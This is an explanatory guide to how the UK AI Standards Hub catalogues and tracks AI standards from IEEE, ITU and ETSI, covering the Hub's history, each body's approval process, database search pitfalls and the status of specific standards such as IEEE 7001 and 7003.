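# How the UK AI Standards Hub covers IEEE, ITU, ETSI and other standards bodies

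## The Hub and the standards bodies outside ISO and IEC

The UK AI Standards Hub is a partnership, begun in 2022, that helps people find, understand and influence technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or good practice for a product, process or service. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract demands it. Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write many of the best-known AI standards. Many others come from IEEE, a US-based engineers' association; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency; and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). For people who follow IEEE, ITU and ETSI, the Hub offers a free online catalogue that includes those bodies' AI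 standards, events where their staff speak, and some help with commenting on drafts. The Hub does not write standards and has no vote of its own at any of these bodies.

### Origins, funding and activities

The Hub started as a government pilot. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced it on 12 January 2022 as "a key output" of the government's National AI Strategy, launched the previous September. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led the pilot. Its partners were NPL, which maintains the country's measurement standards, and the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body. The Hub does not write standards itself, although BSI does.

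Before building the website, the partners held six roundtables and surveyed more than 300 people. The AI Standards Hub reported in its launch post that most of those consulted had very little experience of standards work but thought it highly relevant to their goals and expected the catalogue to be particularly helpful. The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with nearly 300 standards listed, according to the Bayes Centre's *Partner News*.

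The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provided the Hub's seed funding, which Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023) put at about £1.3 million in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, an independent review of the six-month pilot. DSIT also commissioned the review. The reviewers judged the pilot widely successful, and their top recommendation was to plan for financial sustainability. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists a £49,860 contract for a second evaluation, awarded to the consultancy Europe Economics and ending on 27 February 2026. The contract's full title, listed in Stotles' *PS25136*, gives the period under review as April 2023 to March 2025.

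The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four pillars. The observatory is the most relevant here and consists of the Standards Database (the catalogue) and libraries of policy documents, laws and standardisation roadmaps. Community and collaboration covers workshops, live events and online forums. The Hub publishes e-learning material under knowledge and training, on how standards bodies work and how to use what they publish. Research and analysis consists of landscape surveys, gap analyses and policy recommendations.

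The Hub aims to increase the UK's influence on AI standards as well as to provide information about them. Taylor and colleagues recorded the first aim in 2023, and the 2025 contract notice repeats it. For most readers the two aims are compatible, since a catalogue that omitted IEEE or ITU would be of little use to anyone trying to influence standards. But the Hub's practical help is likely to be strongest where the UK has organised representation, which varies greatly between standards bodies.

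### Who runs the Hub now

The three founding partners run the Hub jointly, and no single person appears to head it. The Turing was in charge during the pilot, and as late as 2025 it presented the project at the Paris AI Action Summit "on behalf of the AI Standards Hub" (Paris Peace Forum, *AI Standards Hub*, 2025). By August of that year, the contract notice described the Hub as an initiative led by the Turing, BSI and NPL together.

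Florian Ostmann, the person most closely associated with the Hub, has since left. Ostmann led the Turing's work on it as the institute's Director of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation. On 25 March 2026, the London School of Economics announced that it had appointed Ostmann a Distinguished Policy Fellow in its Data Science Institute (LSE, 2026). Ana Alania, whom the OECD's *Ana Alania* profile credits with "driving the work" of the Hub over two years at the Turing, is now an AI programme manager at NPL, which keeps that experience within the partnership. The Turing has not withdrawn, and the AI Standards Hub still lists several of its researchers, including Arcangelo Leone De Castris, who supports the Hub's development alongside other duties. None of those listed has the title of director of the Hub.

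The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of the firms that certify, test and inspect against standards, now seems to be a fourth working partner in the Hub, though its formal status is unsettled. In the programme for its March 2026 summit in Glasgow, the AI Standards Hub (2026) listed UKAS among its "partner organisations" with NPL, the Turing and BSI, and the UKAS chief executive sat on the closing panel with senior staff from the other three. The Hub's About page describes UKAS under the heading for the organisations behind the Hub, but still defines the partnership as the original three. UKAS promoted the summit on its own website without calling itself a partner. Its involvement makes little difference to a reader interested in IEEE or ITU drafts, because accreditation concerns what happens after a standard exists.

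The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July 2026, announced that DSIT's functions would go to other departments. Responsibility for AI strategy moves to the Cabinet Office, telecoms to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and much of science and technology to a renamed business department. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Hub or technical standards, so it leaves open which department inherits the Hub. This uncertainty matters to anyone who relies on the Hub for long-term tracking, since its financial sustainability was already a worry in 2023.

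### Who decides at each standards body

Each country has one member in ISO and one in IEC, and votes through that member. BSI represents the UK in both organisations and on SC 42, the joint subcommittee that writes their AI standards. A British engineer who wants to change an ISO draft can send comments to BSI or apply to join the BSI committee on the subject. That committee agrees a UK position, which BSI presents to the international committee before casting the UK's vote. An ISO draft passes the main enquiry stage if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

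IEEE has no national seats. Its Standards Association authorises a project, a working group drafts the text, and a separate balloting group votes on it. In some projects the members are individuals, who each have one vote and are supposed to use their own judgement. In others they are organisations, mostly companies, with one vote each. At least 75 per cent of the balloting group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve. A board of the association then checks that the group followed the rules before IEEE publishes the standard. Because there is no British position or delegate to influence, a UK expert has to take part directly, and can then have as much say as anyone else in the group.

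ITU, at the other extreme, is an organisation of governments, with more than 190 member states. Companies, universities and other bodies can pay to join its standardisation sector, ITU-T, and they do much of the drafting in its study groups. For most technical texts, ITU-T posts the draft for a four-week "last call" and approves it if nobody raises a substantive objection. Texts with policy or regulatory implications take a slower route that includes a formal consultation of the member states, and governments make the decision. The government therefore represents the UK in ITU. The Hub's About page still lists DSIT as the department that leads on digital technical standards, which is one reason the department's break-up matters for this part of the Hub's work. Telecoms policy is moving to the culture department, and responsibility for ITU may well follow, but the fact sheet does not confirm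 this.

ETSI combines direct membership with national voting. Its members, which include companies, research institutes and public authorities, write its documents in technical committees that work by consensus, with a weighted vote if consensus fails. Most ETSI documents need only the committee's approval. For a European Norm (EN), ETSI also sends the draft to the national standards organisations, which consult the public in their own countries and then cast weighted national votes. BSI does this for the UK, which kept its place in the system after leaving the European Union. However, under a 2022 EU regulation, only national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area may decide on standards that the European Commission has formally requested, so BSI has no vote on those.

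The Hub also lists standards from smaller or more specialised publishers, such as SAE (vehicles and aerospace), the German engineers' association VDI, the European committee CEN and the national body Danish Standards.

The Hub's access to these bodies depends on BSI's. Through BSI it has a direct route into ISO, IEC and the national vote on most European Norms. At ETSI this route is limited, because the national vote comes after the committee has made the main technical choices and does not apply to ETSI documents other than European Norms. An organisation that wants to shape an ETSI text from the beginning needs to be a member or work through one. The Hub's link to ITU is indirect. According to a biography published by the AI Standards Hub (2025), BSI's Sahar Danesh, whom the Hub calls a founding partner, supports government engagement with standards bodies "including ETSI and ITU". That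 gives the Hub a knowledgeable contact close to the UK delegation, but not a seat. The Hub has no institutional route into IEEE. Staff of the Turing, NPL or BSI can join IEEE working groups, but only on the same terms as everybody else.

During the pilot, the Hub recommended that its users comment on four draft standards. Taylor and colleagues list 793 clicks through to the BSI website that hosted the drafts among the pilot's achievements, but they give no equivalent figure for IEEE, ITU or ETSI. Government policy also seems to favour ISO and IEC. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2025) gave them as the examples of the international processes through which the government supports AI standards. This evidence is not conclusive, since the pilot lasted only six months and the minister was giving examples, not a full list. Still, the Hub is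 likely to be more useful for learning about IEEE and ITU work than for taking part in it.

### What the documents are and what force they have

The Standards Database lists documents of very different weight. The main distinction is between normative documents, which set requirements for products or organisations, and informative ones, which only explain, survey or advise. A document's title often doesn't show which kind it is. All the documents below are voluntary in themselves.

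| Document | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE standard | IEEE balloting group, then the association's board | Normative: "shall" marks what a user must do to claim conformity |
| IEEE recommended practice | Same process | Weaker: mostly "should", setting out preferred methods |
| IEEE P-project | Nobody yet; IEEE has only authorised the work | None: a draft that may change or lapse |
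| ITU-T Recommendation | ITU-T members, with governments deciding on policy matters | ITU's formal standard; binding only where national law adopts it |
| ITU-T Supplement | An ITU-T study group | Informative: background to Recommendations |
| ITU-T focus group report | The temporary group that wrote it | None as a standard: raw material for a study group |
| ETSI Group Report | An ETSI industry specification group | Informative |
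| ETSI Technical Report | An ETSI technical committee | Informative |
| ETSI Technical Specification | An ETSI technical committee | Normative, with no national vote |
| ETSI European Norm | National standards organisations | Normative; national bodies must adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

An ITU-T Recommendation is, despite its name, the most formal technical document that ITU-T issues, whereas an IEEE recommended practice ranks below a full standard. The letter P before an IEEE number is easy to overlook, but it means the project is still in development, so readers can't rely on the document as they would on a published standard. IEEE drops the P on publication. ITU-T also publishes reports from focus groups, which are open to people from outside its membership. These reports carry ITU's name and can be long, but the parent study group is free to use or ignore the material.

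At ETSI the same subject can pass through several of these forms. An industry group on securing AI produced Group Reports, which described threats and possible defences. Its successor, the technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), can issue specifications and draft European Norms. The committee first published its baseline security requirements for AI as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and they later became a European Norm, EN 304 223. The committee itself approved the specification, but the norm went to a vote of national bodies, and BSI has to adopt it as a British standard.

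## Finding a standard in the Standards Database

According to the AI Standards Hub's launch post, *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, the Standards Database covers published standards and those still under development. It includes AI-specific standards, which deal with AI directly, and "AI-enabling" standards, which cover subjects such as data and IT governance that matter to AI but are not unique to it. Khullar lists cybersecurity and software engineering as further AI-enabling subjects in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*.

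In practice, the AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database* covers a broad range of documents. In May 2026 its first results included a German guide to communication networks on construction sites, whose summary mentions AI only in passing. Before launch, people at the Hub's workshops had complained that they could not tell which AI standards existed or which applied to their own work. A broad catalogue helps users find out what exists but makes the relevant standards harder to pick out, so users rely heavily on the filters.

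At launch, the database held nearly 300 standards from 15 bodies, with a stated focus on ISO, IEC, ITU, ETSI and IEEE because of the volume of their AI work. Taylor and colleagues recorded 346 standards by the end of the pilot in March 2023. The Hub gave the total as "more than 500" in both November 2025 and May 2026, but this is a minimum, so it isn't clear from this figure whether the database grew between those dates. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, compared that total with the 420 standards in a similar Canadian database and pointed out that both include data, privacy and cybersecurity standards written for other purposes. ITU's separate *AI Standards Exchange Database* has more than 870 entries, but these include "related technical publications" as well as standards.

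The Hub publishes no current count for each standards body, so readers can't tell from its figures how much of the catalogue comes from IEEE, ITU or ETSI, or whether it covers one less thoroughly than another. They can't judge this from a page of search results either, because it displays only a dozen or so entries, which may all come from one batch of updates.

### Running a search

The database search may be temporarily unavailable. By August 2026 the AI Standards Hub had posted a notice that it was "currently transitioning" to a new phase and would reopen soon. The reopened site may have a different search page, so the description below applies to the database as it stood in May 2026.

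The best starting point is a keyword, either the standard's number (7001, for instance) or, if the reader doesn't know it, a subject word such as "transparency". The issuing-body filter then narrows the results to one organisation. The domain filter separates horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, from vertical ones, which are for a single sector or use. The next filters to try are topic and type, and then scope, which separates AI-specific standards from AI-enabling ones. The scope filter is worth using early if the reader wants only standards about AI itself. The application filter narrows results by the kind of AI technology.

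The Hub described a longer list of filters at launch than the page had in May 2026:

| Filter | What it selects | Launch post, 2022 | Database page, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | The organisation responsible | Yes | Yes |
| Domain | Horizontal or vertical | Yes | Yes |
| Topic | For example bias, explainability or privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Type | For example terminology, processes or performance requirements | Yes | Yes |
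| Scope | AI-specific or AI-enabling | Yes | Yes |
| Application | For example computer vision or robotics | Yes | Yes |
| Stage | Pre-draft, draft or published | Yes | Not listed |
| Open for comment | Drafts in public consultation | Yes | Not listed |
| Free to access | Documents that cost nothing to read | Yes | Not listed |

The three filters missing from the later page are a loss for anyone who follows drafts or has no budget for buying standards. Users interviewed during the pilot had found being able to identify a standard's stage particularly useful. Readers can partly work around the loss, because in May 2026 each search result still carried the word "Draft" or "Published", and an individual record can show whether the document is free. For open consultations, the AI Standards Hub home page still offered a search for standards "open for comment" in June 2025, with a note that the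 website tracked when standards were in that phase. That search may have survived separately from the main filters.

After finding the right record, a reader with an account can follow it. The Hub saves followed standards in a personal library and, according to the launch post, sends a notification when one changes, such as when a draft enters public consultation or becomes a published standard. This may be the most useful feature for someone tracking IEEE or ITU work, because they would not have to check several websites by hand.

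It is hard to judge how well the alerts work. Taylor and colleagues counted ten notices of a status change during the six-month pilot, compared with more than 6,000 searches. That is few for a catalogue of over 300 standards, but standards move slowly and few may have changed stage in that time. There is no later figure. Every entry on the results pages of November 2025 and May 2026 had "0 followers", which suggests that few people use the feature, at least for newly updated records.

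The Hub's email newsletter is a weaker alternative. It went out every two weeks during the pilot, but the six most recent issues in the AI Standards Hub's *Newsletters* archive, up to 1 June 2026, are two to four months apart, so a four-week ITU-T last call could open and close between issues.

### The record for IEEE 7001-2021

IEEE 7001-2021 sets requirements for the transparency of autonomous systems, and its record is one of the fuller ones. The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021* page starts with the number, the title and the date of the last update, 18 July 2024. Below them, a line with three stages (pre-draft, draft, published) shows that IEEE published the standard on 4 March 2022. The number includes 2021 because IEEE approved the standard that year. Next is a note that the standard is free to read through GET, an IEEE programme that opens selected standards to the public. This note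 is the most useful part of the page for many readers because standards can be expensive.

The abstract describes "measurable, testable levels of transparency" against which an assessor can judge a system. The scope text is much longer and more useful. The standard covers physical systems, such as automated vehicles and care robots, and software, such as chatbots and tools that recommend a medical diagnosis. It focuses particularly on systems that could cause direct or indirect harm, whether physical, psychological, economic or of another kind. It also covers systems that use machine learning and the data sets used to train them.

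The scope text also sets limits that a reader could easily miss from the title. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency and the requirements a system must meet to reach each one, but it contains no advice on how to design a transparent system. It covers how the parts of a single system interact, but not the transparency of one system to another. IEEE intends it as an umbrella standard, from which others could develop more specific standards for, say, vehicles or healthcare. A separate statement of purpose traces the project to *Ethically Aligned Design*, an earlier IEEE document that made transparency one of eight general principles.

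The record's only category is "Domain: Horizontal". It omits topic, type, application and scope, which the Hub said at launch every record would display. If the filters use the same categories, someone searching by topic could miss a standard that is entirely about transparency. The record names IEEE as the responsible organisation but not the committee or working group, which the Hub had also promised to include and which a reader would need to know to get involved. The discussion forum contains only the Hub's generic invitation to share thoughts, and posting requires a login.

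The record also doesn't help a reader decide whether the standard is any good. The abstract, scope and purpose are IEEE's own words, complete with its copyright notices, and the Hub adds no assessment. As is normal for a catalogue, the record includes no user reviews, no list of organisations that apply the standard and no evidence that applying it makes systems easier to understand. It gives enough information to decide whether IEEE 7001 is worth reading, especially as the standard is free, but a company choosing a standard to adopt would have to look elsewhere for evidence.

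### Where searches go wrong

The AI Standards Hub's labels make some records hard to find or misleading, and one standard can also have two records. One listing on the Hub's site shows IEEE 2937-2022, on benchmarking AI servers, twice in a row. The two pages, both called *IEEE 2937-2022*, give the same title, publication date (14 September 2022) and update date (18 July 2024), but one has IEEE's abstract and the other has only a two-sentence statement of scope. A reader who opens the shorter page might conclude that the Hub has little information on the standard. Someone who follows one of the pages might miss an alert if the Hub updates only the other.

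IEEE has two labels. The listing with the duplicate uses the long form, "IEEE The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Inc.", and includes several standards from the IEEE 7000 series on the ethical and social effects of autonomous systems, among them IEEE 7001, 7002 and 7005. In November 2025, results in the *Standards Database* had newer IEEE recommended practices under plain "IEEE". IEEE 7001 has the long form in the listing but "IEEE" in its individual record. If the issuing-body filter treats these labels as two organisations, choosing one would hide part of IEEE's work.

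Other results show no issuing body. In May 2026 one of these was a document on continuous auditing, a way of checking AI systems repeatedly instead of certifying them once. A separate AI Standards Hub listing places the same document under ETSI, and ETSI identifies it as its Technical Specification TS 104 008. The fault here seems to lie in the results page rather than the underlying record, but a reader scanning the results for "ETSI" would still miss the document.

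A more serious error combines two publications in one entry. The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 30105-9:2023* entry has the number and title of an international specification on outsourced business services, published in June 2023 (ISO, 2023). The summary beneath begins with a different number, SA/SNZ TS ISO/IEC 30105.9:2025, which belongs to a joint Australian and New Zealand adoption of that specification. Standards New Zealand's *4 Joint Australian/New Zealand Adoptions of ISO/IEC Technical Specification* invited public comments on the adoption, but in May 2026 the database's results page gave ISO as the standards body for the summary. The two publications probably have much the same technical content, since an adoption is meant to take over an existing text. But they have different publishers and dates, and anyone who cites or buys a standard based on this entry could end up with the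 wrong one.

A standard's update date also doesn't necessarily show when someone last checked that standard. Every result displayed in November 2025 was dated 14 April 2025, and every result displayed in May 2026 was dated 27 April 2026. These shared dates suggest that the Hub processes many records together, so each is probably the date of a bulk update. They don't show that the whole database changed on one day, because the page may list the latest updates first, and a large batch could then fill the displayed results.

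Searching more than once gets around most of these faults. A reader should try the number, then a distinctive word from the title, and only then the issuing body, under each of its labels. It is safer to leave out prefixes and part numbers, because publishers punctuate them differently. For example, "30105" covers both the international "30105-9" and the Australian and New Zealand "30105.9". When two results look alike, it is worth opening both. A reader should run these searches in the Standards Database itself, because the search box for the whole AI Standards Hub site also returns the empty discussion topics attached to individual standards, which make useful results hard to find.

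### Copies in the OECD catalogue

The Hub's descriptions also appear in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. Khullar explains that the Hub supplies only entries from the Standards Database for published standards that focus on AI. It leaves out drafts and AI-enabling standards, so the catalogue is at best a partial substitute while the Hub's own site is closed.

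The OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021* entry copies the scope text from the Hub's record almost word for word, credits the Hub with compiling the information and links back to the Standards Database. Like the Hub's record, it has no use cases from people who have applied the standard. The OECD's *IEEE 2937-2022* entry likewise copies the abstract from the fuller of the Hub's two records for that standard.

Weak descriptions can spread between catalogues. The OECD's *ETSI GR SAI 001 V 1.1.1* entry, also credited to the Hub, concerns a published report that classifies threats to AI systems, but the description is in the future tense: the document "will seek to align terminology" and "will define" its terms. ETSI presumably wrote this as a plan for the work, and nobody replaced it after publication. The credit line also calls the document a "standard", but the letters GR mark it as a Group Report, which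 is only informative.

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, and entries are removed if they go two years without an update. However, a disclaimer on the same page states that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools themselves. Staff probably check each tool's description and take no position on its merits, but the ETSI entry suggests that even the check on descriptions can be light. A reader who finds the same details in both catalogues therefore has only one source, the Hub, and still needs to confirm them with the body that issued the document.

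## Checking IEEE and ITU entries against their source

A reader can check a record in a few minutes by taking the number from the Hub's record, opening the issuing body's page for that number, and comparing the stage, date and scope. If the two pages differ, the issuing body's page is more reliable, because only that body can approve, revise or withdraw the standard. Many IEEE entries in the Hub's listings show no number, but searching the web for a distinctive phrase from the description should lead to the right page, since the Hub mostly copies IEEE's wording.

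The most important line on an IEEE page is the status. "Active Standard" means IEEE has approved the document. "Active PAR" means IEEE has approved only a project authorization request, which is a proposal to write a standard, so the work is still a P-project.

The page for the individual standard is a safer source than IEEE's lists, which also go out of date. IEEE's AI portfolio list has 7003 under its published number but describes it as a "draft standard". IEEE SA's overview page, *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, still has a P in front of 7002 and 7009, both long published. In May 2026, the list on IEEE's *Society for Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee* page still showed 7012 as in development, four months after its publication. The committee had corrected this by July.

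### The IEEE 7000 series

The 7000 series grew out of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems that IEEE launched in April 2016, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published*, a news item from the UK research institute Horizon.

Several of the standards describe processes for an organisation to follow. IEEE 7000 is a method for finding out which ethical values matter to the people concerned and tracing those values through to the design, and it is meant for organisations of any size (IEEE, 2021). It is also a joint international standard, numbered 24748-7000-2022, so a reader may come across the same work twice. IEEE 7002 covers the handling of personal data and includes checklists that organisations can use to assess their own privacy practices (IEEE, 2022).

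Other standards in the series are narrower. IEEE 7007 defines concepts for ethical robotics in a formal language, and IEEE (2021) warns that users need some knowledge of formal logic. IEEE 7012 lets individuals offer their own privacy terms to websites and AI agents instead of accepting a company's. They choose from a set of standard agreements kept by a neutral body. IEEE (2026) compares this arrangement to Creative Commons licences. IEEE 7014 is for systems that imitate human empathy.

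| Number | Subject | Status at IEEE | Hub record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Ethical values in system design | Published 15 September 2021 | Yes, in a listing |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency | Published 4 March 2022 | Yes; stage and date agree |
| 7002-2022 | Data privacy | Published 19 April 2022 | Yes; stage and date agree |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Published 24 January 2025 | Yes; "draft" in an older record, apparently "published" in 2026 |
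| 7005-2021 | Employers' use of staff data | Published | Yes, in a listing |
| 7007-2021 | Concepts for ethical robotics | Published 12 November 2021 | Yes; stage and date agree |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Published 5 July 2024 | Yes; stage and date agree, older description |
| 7012-2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published 20 January 2026 | None found |
| 7014-2024 | Imitated empathy | Published 28 June 2024 | None found |
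| P7008 | Nudging by AI systems | Project, authorised June 2017 | Yes, as "pre-draft" |
| P7018 | Security of generative models | Project, authorised June 2023 | Yes, in a listing |

The Hub may still have a record of a standard marked "None found", because its listings show only part of the catalogue. Both standards marked this way come from IEEE's committee on the social implications of technology, but the Hub does list that committee's work on AI procurement.

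The series is still growing. P7009.1, which IEEE authorised in November 2024, covers how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves anomalously (IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*). P7022, authorised in March 2026, covers generative and agentic AI in businesses. IEEE plans to require continuous monitoring and a procedure for escalating problems, but the scope excludes controls on an agent's multi-step planning. An older project, P7004, on data about children and students, has been open since June 2020 and has not yet produced a standard (IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*).

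### From project to published standard

A P-project begins with the authorization request, which sets out the title and scope. IEEE's New Standards Committee reviews the request and any later changes, then makes a recommendation to the association's board, which decides. In September 2025, the committee recommended approving modified requests for 14 projects, including one on platforms for managing language models and one on the ethical properties of autonomous systems, and withdrawing a project on electronic test data, according to minutes published by IEEE SA (2025). A Hub record for a P-project can therefore give the wrong scope or describe work that IEEE has dropped.

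Once IEEE authorises the project, a working group writes the draft and sends it to the balloting group, which votes under the 75 per cent rules described earlier. The working group responds to any comments voters attach, and if it makes substantial changes, the balloting group looks at the draft again. The board then gives final approval, and IEEE edits and publishes the text.

The time this takes varies widely. IEEE 7012 took almost eight years from authorisation to approval, whereas 7014.1, a recommended practice on AI companions and assistants that imitate empathy, took less than two. The time from approval to publication is more predictable. For the eight standards with full publication dates in the table, it was between about six weeks and three months. A standard's status can be confusing during this gap. IEEE (2026) listed 7014.1 as an "Active Standard" after approving it on 12 February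 2026, but the title still included "Approved Draft" and the page had no publication date.

Before a standard is approved, its IEEE page gives little idea of how close the project is to a vote, because "Active PAR" covers everything from the first meeting to the last round of comments. The Hub's stages are more detailed in principle, but may be out of date. The AI Standards Hub's record for *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (P7008), last updated in July 2024, listed the project as "pre-draft" with a date of June 2017. The project is still active, but its scope has changed. The Hub's text describes an account of typical nudges (suggestions or manipulations designed to influence a user). IEEE now also plans to require organisations to produce evidence that they have taken adequate steps to prevent harm, which would be much more demanding.

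### P7003 on algorithmic bias

P7003 is a useful test of the Hub's records because its status changed recently. The AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* record, last updated on 18 July 2024, listed it as a draft dated 17 February 2017. This was correct at the time. A contributor signing as mu wrote in an online discussion group, shortly after IEEE published 7009 that July, that P7003 was in a "comment response period". IEEE approved the standard on 11 December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024 (IEEE, 2025). Anyone who relied on the July 2024 record after that would have thought the standard was unfinished.

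A 2026 AI Standards Hub listing includes what appears to be the same work, now marked as published and last updated on 19 January 2026. The entry shows no number, but its opening words match those of the older record. If it is the same work, the Hub corrected the stage within about a year of publication. The Hub may have corrected the bias entry months before the January update and then updated it in a batch, since the neighbouring entry, apparently for a privacy standard published in 2022, has the same update date.

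Timing may also have played a part. The Hub last updated its individual records for 7002, 7007 and 7009 on 7 January 2025, 17 days before IEEE published 7003. If the Hub works in batches, a standard published just after one batch has to wait for the next. One case isn't enough to tell how long that wait usually is.

The description is a bigger problem than the stage, because the Hub seems to have kept the project-era text after marking the standard as published. According to the fuller text in the older AI Standards Hub record, the standard gives users methods for certifying what they did to remove negative bias. IEEE's current description covers only processes and methods to help users address bias in the creation of algorithms, and it omits the benchmarking procedures mentioned in the older text. A company that read only the Hub's version might adopt 7003 expecting a route to certification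 that IEEE no longer describes.

IEEE's page dates the project's authorisation to September 2023, although work had begun about six years earlier. This suggests that IEEE reauthorised the project, and it may have rewritten the scope at the same time. If it did, the Hub's description was already out of date when the Hub updated the record in July 2024, although the record gave the right stage.

The AI Standards Hub's record for IEEE 7009, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, has a similar fault. It gives the correct publication date, 5 July 2024, but still describes the standard as including procedures for certifying a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong". The summary in IEEE (2024) mentions neither certification nor a scale. It may have left them out, so readers who need them should check the standard itself.

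The 7003 entry is easy to check against the standard itself because IEEE offers the PDF for free, as it does for 7000, 7001, 7002, 7007, 7012 and 7014. StandICT.eu's catalogue is less helpful because its *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* entry also has the description from when the standard was still a project, under the old number P7003.

### Language models, agents and "rogue AI"

The Hub also lists many IEEE projects outside the 7000 series, and the newer ones are mostly about language models. One listing includes work on measuring the capabilities of foundation models, evaluating large language models, and connecting language model applications with agents and human users. It gives descriptions without project numbers, but the wording of the last two matches the entries for P3419 (evaluation) and P3394 (agent interface) in IEEE's portfolio list. The Hub also lists P3428, a project on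 agents for education.

The Hub lists P3395, IEEE's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* for AI models. The risks named in its description include malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and "rogue AI's". IEEE's page for the project gives its status as "Active PAR" and its authorisation date as 21 September 2023. On the same day IEEE authorised P3396, a recommended practice on defining and evaluating AI risk, safety and trustworthiness, which the Hub also lists. P3395 is missing from IEEE's portfolio list, so someone who checked only that list might conclude that the project had ended.

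According to its scope, P3395 will define terms and set out a strategy for reducing risks from the behaviour of AI models, but will describe the applications only in general terms. This leaves open how specific its requirements will be. Marina Cortês, who chairs the working group, and nine co-authors present *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) as the first in a series of papers to inform the standard. It is neither a draft of the standard nor an IEEE position. Its abstract misprints the project number as "p3995", so it is safer to search by title.

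### ITU Recommendations and focus groups

ITU entries are easier to check because most of them include a date. For example, the AI Standards Hub lists ITU-T F.748.44 (03/2025), which sets criteria for assessing foundation models. The figures in brackets are the month and year of approval, which matter because ITU can revise a Recommendation without changing its number. Readers can look up the number on ITU's website, compare the date with the Hub's, and check whether that edition is still in force. The Hub sometimes puts "Recommendation" or "ITU-T" before the number, so the number alone, such as "F.748.44", is the best search term.

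The Hub's ITU coverage seems reasonably current. Its June 2026 listing included Recommendations from August, October and November 2025, so the Hub had added the oldest of these within about ten months of approval and the newest within seven. Every document listed was a Recommendation except one Supplement, a glossary of AI terms related to environmental efficiency. The listing is only part of the Hub's ITU coverage, but it included no focus group reports, so a reader who wants them should go directly to ITU.

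An ITU-T study group sets up a focus group when it wants quick work on a subject that existing groups don't cover. Focus groups are usually short-lived, and ITU lets them organise and finance themselves and choose their own leaders, methods and types of document. If the parent study group turns a focus group's report into a draft Recommendation, that draft still needs the usual approval.

For example, Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, set up a focus group on machine learning for 5G in late 2017. The focus group wrote a specification for fitting machine learning into a network, and the study group used it as the basis for Recommendation Y.3172, which ITU approved in June 2019. Y.3172 is an architectural framework that sets out the components such a network needs and how they relate. The AI Standards Hub lists Y.3172 and a later Recommendation on running machine learning models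 in the same networks. The Hub's short description of Y.3172 doesn't mention the focus group, so someone following the subject there would probably have found the work only after the main design choices were settled.

Five focus groups on AI are now active:

| Subject | Parent study group | Started | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native networks | 13 | July 2024 | Changes to network architecture to make full use of AI |
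| Embodied AI | 21 | February 2026 | AI that senses and acts in the physical world, for multimedia uses |
| Smart sustainable cities | 20 | May 2026 | Making AI work with city services, sensors and digital models |
| Trust and identity | 17 | June 2026 | Digital identity and trust for people and AI agents |
| AI and energy | 5 | October 2026 | Energy used by AI computing, and AI in power systems |

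The trust and identity group is the most relevant to AI agents. ITU announced it on 9 July 2026, and its planned outputs include common terms, reference architectures, security benchmarks and a roadmap for possible standards, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). The group also plans to work on how agents can find and authenticate one another, and how people can hold them to account. ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, and CADE lists the second for January 2027 in Geneva. The smart cities group is due to meet in Manchester on 9 and 10 December 2026. ITU's own pages are a better source for such dates than the Hub's infrequent newsletter.

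### The AI Standards Exchange Database

The AI Standards Exchange Database is the main alternative to the Hub for searching across several standards bodies. ITU launched it in July 2025 with more than 700 entries, and it had more than 870 by mid-2026. The entries come from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols. IEEE contributed more than 100 of its AI-related standards. The idea for the database came from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, according to IEEE (2025). The Hub is one of the Exchange's partners but has kept a separate catalogue.

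The Exchange is larger, but which catalogue suits a search depends more on the publishers each one covers. ETSI is not one of the five bodies that supply the Exchange. Unless it has since joined, the Hub is the better place to look for ETSI's work on AI security, and for standards from BSI, CEN and the specialist publishers. The Hub also marks drafts, so readers can find work in progress and then check its status at the source. The Exchange is the better place to start for published international standards from ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE, and for anything from the IETF, particularly while the Hub's search is closed. A reader who already knows a standard's number can go straight to the issuing body.

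## Commenting on drafts and meeting the standards bodies

The Hub engaged most clearly with a draft from outside ISO and IEC in the case of EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline security standard for AI. It held an online session about the draft on 6 November 2025, while the national vote was still open. Participants could put questions to people close to the draft, but the requirements ETSI adopted a month later are the same as those it had published in April.

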